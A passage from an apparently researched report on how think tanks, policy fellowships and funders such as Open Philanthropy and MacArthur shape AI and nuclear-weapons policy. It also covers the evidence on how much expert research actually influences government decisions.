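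Two newer schemes put specialists directly into government offices. One of them, TechCongress, places people with technical backgrounds in Congress. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, 35 of whom (about 27 per cent) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the latest advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. Another 15 fellows started in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

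The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, earlier helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that he met people there who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training and introduces them to possible hosts. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow's salary. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. A recent notice at Rutgers University lists a range from $78,000 to more than $190,000. That is enough to interest mid-career engineers, though many could earn more at an AI company.

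By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, states that every fellow who had finished by then stayed in policy or public service. This measure counts a move to a think tank as a success, while the 27 per cent figure for TechCongress includes only jobs in Congress, so the two are not directly comparable.

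Other organisations have followed with fellowships of their own. In July 2026 the AI Rapid Response Fellowship advertised one-year posts in federal offices for experienced specialists (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026). GovAI ran a summer fellowship in Washington (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists now has fellows working on AI safety policy (*Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026).

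### The argument over Horizon

Horizon began with almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant-maker spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a threat to human survival.

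In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, draft AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. A fourth fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a supporter of licensing for AI developers. The practice was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

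Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Lazzaro described the scheme as Silicon Valley influencing officials from the inside. Open Philanthropy did have ties to the industry: it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But later events don't fit this criticism well, because many effective altruists supported SB 1047, which large AI companies opposed, and export controls, which chip companies have resisted.

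Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the start, that Horizon took no positions on policy, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to advance particular policies. This rule would stop a crude attempt to buy influence, but it would not exclude a donor who expects that more AI specialists in government will lead to more concern about AI, since that donor does not need to ask for anything. Zwetsloot's stronger argument was that the government lacked independent expertise and, without the fellows, would have to rely on the companies.

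After 2025 the criticism came more from the right. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for the Republican senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubt export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

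*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Horizon had been recruiting for federal posts two months earlier, so the hostility had not ended its programme, but it does make the programme's future less certain because fellows need hosts willing to take them as well as salaries.

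### Who pays for research on nuclear weapons

People had asked similar questions about nuclear experts, but few had tried to answer them systematically. *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, is the most thorough attempt. They checked whether the acknowledged funders of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and security included either companies with contracts to build nuclear weapons or governments that explicitly base their security on nuclear deterrence. Effectively all the think tanks took money from at least one of these two groups. Funding from donors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison.

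Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed analysts at the institutes and people who manage grants for donors, and summarized the results for general readers in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst said that an institute had cancelled a project after a major funder intervened. Most of the analysts admitted that they had censored themselves, softening an argument or avoiding a subject to keep from offending a funder, and all of them considered this a serious problem for the field. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare donors away.

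A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapons said the company funded institutes to improve its brand, and hoped they would hesitate to harm its interests. The manager had little interest in their research, saying, "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere."

Egeland and Pelopidas think donors have most influence through their choice of whom to fund. Pelopidas explained this in *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a discussion held by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. Staff often respond to questions about their institute's funding by saying that they believe what they write, and Pelopidas accepts that they do. But if an institute hires people whose views suit its donors, the money will have affected its work even if every analyst is sincere.

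Because nearly every institute took such money, Egeland and Pelopidas had no comparison group, so their survey cannot show whether the money changes what institutes recommend. Most institutes did not publish exact amounts, and a donation that pays for half a budget probably matters more than one that pays for a conference. The category of governments is also very broad and seems to cover most NATO members, including Norway, which helped bring about the ban treaty.

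The case that funding affects research therefore rests on the interviews. They are good evidence that self-censorship happens, because the analysts had little to gain by admitting it. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The study cannot show that a donor influenced any particular report. Egeland and Pelopidas say they value and rely on the work of many of these institutes, and worry mainly about the overall range of views in the field.

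Samore, by contrast, complains that outside experts have to offer something newer than existing policy, even if it is impractical, to get attention and money. Before the 2010 nuclear security summit, he briefed specialists, hoping they would praise the results, but several asked for a comprehensive treaty with compulsory inspections. Samore had foundations in mind, while many donors in the study were governments and companies, so both accounts may be right. Institutes may also recommend modest changes because officials ignore radical ones, in which case they would do so whoever paid them.

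### How much money is involved

The Quincy Institute tried to add up the funding of 50 prominent American think tanks from 2019 to 2023 in its January 2025 report, *Big Ideas and Big Money*.

| Source | Total, 2019–2023 | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At least $1.49 billion | RAND, with more than $1.4 billion |
| Foreign governments | More than $110 million | Atlantic Council, $20.8 million; Brookings, $17.1 million; German Marshall Fund, $16.1 million |
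| Large defence contractors | More than $34.7 million | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million; Center for a New American Security, $6.6 million; CSIS, $4.1 million |

The true figures are probably higher, because institutes often report a gift as a range and Quincy used the bottom of each range, and because 18 of the 50 institutes disclosed almost nothing about their donors. Of the 32 that published a donor list, 20 had taken money from defense contractors. Those 20 received an average of about $350,000 a year each, enough to pay for a few analysts, though the Atlantic Council received about $2 million a year.

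Some contractors also have people on institutes' boards. Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* reports that the Atlantic Council's advisory board included two chief executives of companies working on nuclear weapons and a third who had recently stepped down. It also describes a 2021 study of 12 institutes, which found that 21 such companies had given them $10 million in one year. The people who did the study wrote the article, and they argue for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They say their figures do not prove that the money influenced any research.

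Leaked emails show that in 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a private report on whether the country should join the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that was making it hard for the Emirates to import armed drones. The Emirati ambassador praised the report and passed it to senior officials at home. The American government did not announce plans to sell the country armed drones until 2020, and the emails do not show that the report influenced that decision.

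In the other case, the Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some small changes but kept the main argument. The donor's access to the draft seems to have changed little, though such access is a reason for suspicion.

Quincy updated its figures in March 2026, a few weeks after the United States went to war with Iran. *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) now covers 75 think tanks. In 2024 they received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors, and about 40 per cent of them disclosed no donors. The data are too weak to support the press release's suggestion that this money might explain why so many institutes supported the war. Three of the supporters it names, including the American Enterprise Institute, do not publish their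 donors, so the figures contain nothing about them. Quincy itself had warned in its 2025 report that its data did not imply causation.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves

Foundations once gave nuclear researchers an alternative to funding from governments and weapons companies. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations were making grants in international security in 1984, but only 25 were by 1994. The Cold War had ended, and some donors doubted that their money had helped to end it. The Ford Foundation and others withdrew in the following decade, and many institutes turned to governments for support.

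The MacArthur Foundation of Chicago continued its funding, giving $460 million over about three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, as it reports in *Nuclear Challenges*. The later grants were part of a "Big Bet", a fixed-term programme with very ambitious aims. MacArthur wanted a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030.

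An outside evaluation in 2020 found that the institutes MacArthur funded had made a significant difference. They produced credible proposals, kept talks between rival countries going, and contributed to small reductions in nuclear material. But the evaluators saw no likely route to the two goals. In February 2021, MacArthur announced that it would leave the field (*$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*) after a final $30 million in grants.

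MacArthur's decision to leave the field followed logically from its goals, but the goals were a strange test, because only governments can negotiate an agreement on nuclear material and Pakistan had been blocking the talks for years. Persbo and Seyle criticise MacArthur for leaving when it could have changed its objectives. Both work for PAX sapiens, which makes grants in the same field and has a programme on nuclear risks, so they have an interest in more funding, but their criticism is fair.

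MacArthur's departure roughly halved philanthropic funding for nuclear security. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of MacArthur's largest grantees, called it "a big blow for the field". The grants ended in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and MacArthur's own *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* acknowledges that the programme closed when nuclear risks were high. It also found that many of the main institutes had made progress in finding other money. If that money comes from governments and contractors, MacArthur's exit will have deepened the dependence that Egeland and Pelopidas describe. Some of MacArthur's last grants went to researchers who challenge the theory of deterrence, work that few other donors want to pay for.

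In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York and four other funders, one of them anonymous, set up a two-year, $10.2 million consortium. That is about $5 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur had been spending under its Big Bet, although the members also make grants separately. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It awarded $5.4 million, about 8 per cent of the total requested in the promising proposals, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

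Longview, a member of the consortium, advises wealthy donors, many of whom are interested in effective altruism. Carl Robichaud, who runs its nuclear programme, used to make similar grants at the Carnegie Corporation. His colleague Matthew Gentzel has worked for OpenAI and the Pentagon. Their fund pays for proposals that officials can use when a political opportunity arises, for unofficial dialogues, and for training people to work in government. They are particularly interested in how AI affects nuclear weapons. The first subject on the fund's list is "future-proofing nuclear deterrence", so a donor that doesn't sell weapons may also prefer research that takes deterrence for granted.

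### Who pays for research on AI policy

Open Philanthropy played a larger part in the early years of AI policy than MacArthur did in the nuclear field. In 2019 it gave CSET $55 million over five years to get started. That was $11 million a year, about two-thirds of what MacArthur was spending on all its nuclear grants. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 and has also supported GovAI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. Quincy's tracker does not cover foundations, so it cannot be used to calculate Open Philanthropy's share of all spending on AI policy.

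These institutes share people as well as funders. Matheny, who founded CSET and then ran RAND, also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. Zwetsloot came to Horizon from CSET, and Horizon has placed fellows at RAND. A senator's office could get the same advice from a Horizon fellow, a CSET paper and a RAND briefing, and mistake it for three independent opinions.

Open Philanthropy's defenders point out that hardly anyone else was paying for this work. That was largely true in 2019, when the big foundations were leaving international security and few officials thought advanced AI was urgent. CSET's studies of chip factories and Chinese military purchases were also useful to officials who had no interest in effective altruism. The defence has weakened since then. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI and society. MacArthur,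 which had stopped making nuclear grants two years earlier, was one of its leaders.

The institutes that Open Philanthropy supports do not all agree. Mazarr of RAND and Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagreed sharply over MAIM, although both organisations had received its money. But both men assumed that very advanced AI could threaten international security. A donor's choices are more likely to affect shared assumptions like this one than the details of a policy. Egeland and Pelopidas think funding works this way in the nuclear field. Researchers who care more about discrimination or workers' rights complained in 2023, with good reason, that work on catastrophic risks was better funded than theirs.

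AI companies have a more direct financial interest in policy. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all given money to Brookings, which discloses the gifts in articles about those companies. In December 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems for testing AI, and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The episode showed that a company could pay a respected institute for months without readers finding out, although Epoch's counts of data centres do not depend on OpenAI's goodwill in the same way.

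Companies also lobby the government directly, besides funding research. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 on all issues, including AI, according to Lazzaro. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

Government contracts matter most at RAND, where they pay for much more than AI research. They give its researchers access to officials and classified information that a foundation cannot provide. They also leave RAND vulnerable when the administration changes, particularly if the new administration dislikes RAND's other funders.

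### Safeguards

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but donors can avoid it. Public records show that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. In 2024 Horizon's largest listed gifts were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants while the fund appears in public records as the giver. The records list the purpose of the larger gift as "health" and do not identify the original donors, who may be entirely uncontroversial.

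Congress relies on disclosure too. House committees require witnesses to report conflicts of interest, but the Quincy Institute found that many ignore the rule, and witnesses can avoid it by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no such requirement. Between 2021 and 2024, about a third of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from institutes that name no donors.

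Some institutes refuse certain kinds of money. RAND does not accept funds from firms that mainly supply the Pentagon, although the Pentagon is RAND's largest client. The Heritage Foundation says it has stopped taking money from the defence industry, but it publishes no list of corporate donors that could be used to check this. Horizon says it accepts no government or company funding, according to a directory kept by fundsforNGOs. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used computing credits and free access that they provided.

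Individuals can also give up outside roles that may conflict with their institute's work. In 2023 Matheny was a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, though trustees own no shares in the company. He resigned that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, but RAND had already advised the White House on Biden's executive order, which applied to Anthropic.

The terms of a grant may matter more than its source. Estefanía Terán Valdez, who helps run a worldwide survey of think tanks, argued at the Quincy Institute's discussion that short project grants restrict researchers even when the donor has no agenda, because they leave no time for unfunded questions. General funding over several years gives an institute more freedom to say something unwelcome, but it is harder to get. In the survey, a fifth of think tanks depended on one donor for at least 80 per cent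 of their money. Such an institute can lose its independence or its staff if the donor's priorities change.

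## How influence is measured and what the studies find

An institute that wants another grant usually has to show that its work made a difference. The easiest evidence to offer is a government policy that matches one of its recommendations, but the institute may have caused that policy, given officials reasons for a decision they had already made, or merely agreed with them.

### Cause, justification and agreement

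Some agreement between institutes' recommendations and government policy will occur by chance. Suppose a government has five options and ten institutes each recommend one of them at random. The probability that none of the ten recommends the option the government picks is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. In the other 89 per cent of cases, at least one institute could claim that the government had followed its advice, even if no official had read it.

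| What the institute did | What the records should show | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the policy | Officials held a different view or none, met the institute's work, then changed course | No policy, a later one or a different one |
| Supplied reasons for it | Officials decided first and used the research afterwards | The same policy, with other arguments or weaker support |
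| Agreed with it | Officials reached the idea by another route | The same policy |

To measure influence, a researcher needs to know when officials made up their minds and what they would have done without the research. Private records can sometimes settle the timing. The best guide to what officials would otherwise have done is a comparison with similar officials who never saw the research. The timing of the Nunn–Lugar law is unusually clear, because one plan failed in the Senate shortly before the Harvard briefing and another passed shortly after it. Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet say when its leaders settled on the position they announced with Biden in 2024.

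Influence can also be partial. An institute may get a policy adopted a year earlier or change one of its clauses without being the reason the policy exists.

### Citations in government documents

Citations are the easiest traces of influence to count. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used a database of about 1.8 million American policy documents from January 1998 to September 2021. The database covers 231 think tanks and more than 100 federal, state and city bodies.

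Of the documents that government bodies cited, 32,219 cited at least one scientific publication and 48,944 cited none. Government bodies cited think tanks most often for documents that cited science, and mostly cited one another for the rest. This pattern held at every level of government but was strongest in Congress, where think tanks received close to 58 per cent of the citations to science-based documents.

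Think tanks were the leading source of science-based documents in 13 of 17 policy areas, but in only 8 of 22 fields of research. These categories are too broad to isolate AI or arms control, which falls under "conflicts, war and peace". The comparison includes only think tanks, government bodies and intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, so it does not show how think tanks compare with companies or lobbyists.

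Congressional committees cited different institutes depending on which party held the majority. Kim and colleagues' regression results imply that a House committee document had about 51 per cent higher odds of citing a left-leaning think tank under a Democratic majority than under a Republican one, and about 20 per cent lower odds of citing a right-leaning one. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were about 38 per cent higher under Democrats. The estimated odds of citing a right-leaning one were also slightly higher under Democrats, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero difference. The Senate figures therefore do not support the Republican preference for right-leaning institutes that Kim and colleagues describe. Party control made no clear difference in either chamber to citations of institutes they class as non-ideological, such as RAND.

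A new majority does not change what research exists, so the swing in the House suggests that committees often look for institutes that already support them. Congressional staff told Carol Weiss much the same in the 1980s. But a new chairman also hires different staff and invites different witnesses, and their reports might then change members' minds, so citations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

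Citation counts also miss uncited influence, such as Ashton Carter's breakfast with 16 senators or a private RAND briefing for the Pentagon. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that influence also comes through private meetings, lobbying and people who change jobs.

Citations by other institutes are also a poor measure of respect across the field, because think tanks tend to cite their own side. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Citations were less partisan in documents that drew on science, mainly because both sides cited more work from non-ideological institutes.

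### Experiments on officials

An experiment can isolate the effect of an institute's name. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) tested whether government analysts judge research by its source. Analysts in the British Columbia government read excerpts on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy, then rated their credibility on a four-point scale. For half of the analysts, Doberstein switched the authors' names but left the text unchanged.

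Doberstein reports in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that the names on the studies strongly affected how analysts rated them. Under its real name, an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, received the lowest average rating of the minimum wage studies. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 per cent. If a fifth of analysts had found the excerpt credible under its real name, a rise of that size would bring the share to about half.

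The reverse switch lowered ratings almost as much. When a paper by Toronto economists appeared under the name of a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68 per cent. That would reduce a four-fifths share of higher ratings to about 56 per cent. Overall, analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. In *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), Doberstein repeats and extends the experiment and reports the same results in three more provinces.

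These findings can be true even though American officials in the citation study relied heavily on think tanks for science. An official may trust a university paper more but cite an institute's report because it is shorter, easier to find and about the decision at hand. The Canadian experiment used think tanks with well-known political positions, whereas the American data include RAND and others with no obvious party allegiance. People may also judge a source differently when rating an excerpt for a researcher than when using it at work.

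In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether research changes what governments do. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later to find out which towns were sending such letters.

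Attending the session made a mayor's town 10 percentage points more likely to send letters. In the group that received no invitation, 32 per cent of towns sent them anyway. If the mayors who attended were otherwise typical, about 42 in every 100 of their towns would have sent letters, but only 10 because of the session. An institute that counted all 42 as successes would overstate its effect about fourfold.

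The experiment is strong evidence that research can cause officials to adopt a policy, but the conditions were favourable. The letters were cheap and simple, and a trusted association of towns helped run the session. Some mayors may have acted because they learned that such letters existed, rather than because of what the studies had found. Hjort and colleagues also warn that officials might respond differently to a think tank. In their separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, about a quarter did not change their beliefs after seeing a study's result.

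Researchers can rarely use this method to study arms control, because a treaty has no control group. They could still test parts of the process, such as whether a briefing changes what a legislator's staff believe about verification.

### What people in the field report

For *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Onderco (2025) directly asked people who work on nuclear risk what they had achieved. The project produced more than 40 interviews with researchers, campaigners and funders, mostly from Europe and North America but also from Japan, Kazakhstan and several African countries.

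People in the field had very different ideas of what counts as impact. Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, said the nuclear ban treaty would not exist without ICAN's lobbying. Two African campaigners pointed to their own countries' ratifications. Guy Feugap, an activist in Cameroon, counted it as a success that politicians now accepted a role for outside groups in security discussions. Oliver Meier, a German analyst, cited a change in the language of the German debate. Some people at the start of their careers counted publishing their work or organising an event, though a person can do either without affecting policy.

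Several respondents were reluctant to claim credit. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House said that "unless you're some kind of egomaniac, it's never just you". She also doubted that one of her papers on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons would have had the same impact ten years earlier.

People connected with the ban treaty were delighted with recent years. Many others in the United States and western Europe considered the same years a failure, judging by the fate of American–Russian treaties and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Each group was right by its own measure. But some measures make failure hard to detect, such as the total number of ratifications, which can fall only if a country leaves the treaty. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, rejected the suggestion that slower ratification was a setback and pointed to the ratifications that had already taken place.

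Onderco's answer to whether these groups succeed is that it depends. In Onderco's view, they have "not really" directly reduced the risk that someone will use a nuclear weapon, but they have had more success in bringing new people and ideas into the debate. The negative finding deserves some weight because the project relied on people in the field, and the Carnegie Corporation, one of the field's main donors, paid for it. However, the interviews could not measure the risk of nuclear war or show what it would have been without these groups. If a briefing had stopped an official from making a dangerous mistake, the person who gave it might never have known.

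Lennon reached a similar conclusion in 2006 after interviewing 67 people about three unofficial networks on Asian and Russian security. The networks helped Americans understand other countries' politics and the interests behind official positions. They were less good at producing recommendations, because their varied membership made them informative but also made it hard to agree. Lennon suggests leaving recommendations to small groups that work on one issue. A donor who judged the networks only by changes in policy would miss much of their value.

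### Foundations assess their own grants

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation made 128 nuclear grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014, then hired the consultancy ORS Impact to find out what the grants had achieved. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) draws on 720 reports from grantees and foundation staff and on 35 interviews, 26 of them with grantees, other funders, or the foundation's own staff and advisers.

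ORS Impact's main example of success was the Senate's approval of New START in 2010. Hewlett had funded advocacy, communications training and coordination between groups, and the Ploughshares Fund, another grant-maker, had used Hewlett's support to coordinate the campaign for the treaty. ORS Impact concluded that this approach was a key factor, though not the only one.

The claim is plausible because the vote was fairly close. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26, so it would have failed if seven supporters had voted no. But President Obama had also promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons, partly to win Republican votes. Evidence from the wavering senators or their staff would help to separate the two explanations, but the evaluators relied on people who worked in the nuclear field.

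Another success is easier to trace because the Carnegie Endowment, one of Hewlett's largest grantees, helped create the agreement. Carnegie worked with companies that sell nuclear reactors on a code of conduct covering safety and the spread of weapons. The companies adopted the code, but that does not show how much their behaviour changed.

Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets in seven years, and its staff judged that over 80 per cent of grants had met their targets. ORS Impact doubted that the grantees' reports were candid, because grantees who admitted failure might lose their next grant. It also found that the foundation had kept American ratification of the nuclear test ban as a target even after some interviewees thought the chance had passed.

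The evaluators compared policy change to an iceberg, with laws and treaties above the water and relationships, skills and shared ideas below it. Hewlett Foundation staff also adopted the comparison. The years of groundwork behind the Nunn–Lugar law support it, but it also makes failure harder to recognise. Grantees at first told the evaluators that their work on NATO and on relations between the United States and China had stalled or not succeeded. When the evaluators questioned them further, the grantees described progress, such as movement towards a common vocabulary. An evaluator who keeps asking will usually find some progress like this. ORS Impact's remedy was to set smaller intermediate goals in advance, so that it would be clear when grantees had missed them.

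The same firm later carried out the 2020 evaluation that found no likely route to the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear goals. Much of the difference between the two evaluations' conclusions probably comes from the questions the firm asked. It had declined to judge Hewlett's programme as a success or failure and asked where the money had made a difference, whereas it asked whether MacArthur's programme was on course for two ambitious goals with fixed dates.

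ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) lists four areas in which MacArthur's grantees contributed to government decisions. They include US funding for research into submarine fuel that could not be used in weapons, and the closure of a plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Such lists can mislead because they cover only one foundation's recent grants. Outside experts had also recommended the plutonium scheme, but the evaluation counts only the grantees' contribution to ending it.

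### Scientists and the first atomic bombs

Governments eventually open their files, so historians can often see evidence that interviewers and evaluators cannot. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, uses the history of the Manhattan Project to argue that experts have little power over political leaders. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews the report and retells two of its four cases.

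Interviews with advocates can overstate their influence. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill was hostile from the start, but Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and thought Churchill would come round. A researcher who interviewed Bohr after that meeting would have recorded a success. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, to continue developing the weapons after the war and to put Bohr under surveillance.

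Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the bomb from the beginning, tried to stop its use against Japanese cities. In May 1945 he failed to persuade Oppenheimer, who was advising the committee considering the bomb's use. Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman, which probably never reached him.

Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough to reliably affect a decision, and that only the person who makes it can do so. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) likewise describes politicians, generals and bureaucrats taking control of nuclear technology from the scientists.

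This is too broad a conclusion to draw from one episode. Bohr and Szilard were asking wartime leaders to give up a secret or hold back a weapon that those leaders expected to help them. Szilard had done better in 1939, when he helped write the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. That advice suited a government already worried about Germany. Luck also played some part, since Roosevelt died in April 1945 just as Szilard was hoping to get a memorandum to him. But Roosevelt's treatment of Bohr gives little reason to think the memorandum would have persuaded him.

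Critics of the report reply that a patient community of experts later achieved more than these famous individuals. They cite Adler's history of the ABM Treaty, which describes Szilard as one of the most influential thinkers behind arms control. Szilard was proposing step-by-step cuts in weapons about ten years before such ideas became prominent, and he was among the first to oppose missile defences. Others developed similar ideas, taught them and took them into government. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* similarly concludes that scientists often do best by creating institutions that affect policy indirectly.

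The reply shows that ideas can succeed after their author has failed. It also supports part of Burja and Lerangis's argument, because the community gained influence partly by putting its members into government jobs. The comparison is uneven, however, because Bohr had a few months to persuade Churchill to trust Stalin, whereas the later experts had more than a decade to argue for limits on a system that many senators did not want to pay for.

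The Brazilian experiment seems to contradict this history, since a short talk changed policy in some towns while a Nobel laureate could not persuade Churchill. The most likely reason for the difference is that reminder letters cost little and threatened nobody. If so, the experiment is a better guide to technical rules than to decisions about a country's most important weapons.

### Which methods researchers have used on AI policy

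The clearest test on AI measured whether legislators paid attention to material from a think tank. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in late 2021 in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. They randomly assigned legislators to receive expert information, a story or only background on the think tank, and recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for an online seminar.

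Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one of the stories, about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond, which fits the view that outsiders have the most room to influence policy at the start of policymaking.

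A good story did at least as well as expertise, which is an uncomfortable result for institutes that see expertise as their main advantage. But clicks are only weak evidence of how legislators will vote. All the emails also came from the same think tank, so the experiment could not show whether legislators would have trusted a university or a company more.

The other methods have told researchers less about AI so far. The citation data end in September 2021, a year before the American controls on AI chips and before most of the laws and institutes that now matter in the field. The Hewlett Foundation commissioned an evaluation of its ten-year programme, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), but the programme dealt with cyber policy rather than AI. Historians have mostly drawn lessons from the nuclear past. Langosco, for instance, takes the Manhattan Project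 as a warning that AI researchers who worry about catastrophe will achieve little unless some of them hold decision-making positions. This may be right, but the analogy doesn't measure anyone's influence on AI policy.

State laws offer the best chance of a stronger test. Dozens of American states consider AI bills, so an institute could offer detailed briefings to a random half of the interested legislators and compare the bills that each half introduced. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar experiment in Congress, in which researchers randomly assigned 96 offices either to receive help finding and using research or to go without.

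Nobody can run such a trial on an agreement between the United States and China. Institutes that hope to influence one could instead keep dated notes of what they proposed, to whom, and how officials responded. Historians could later compare those notes with government files, as they did with Bohr's account of his meeting with Roosevelt.
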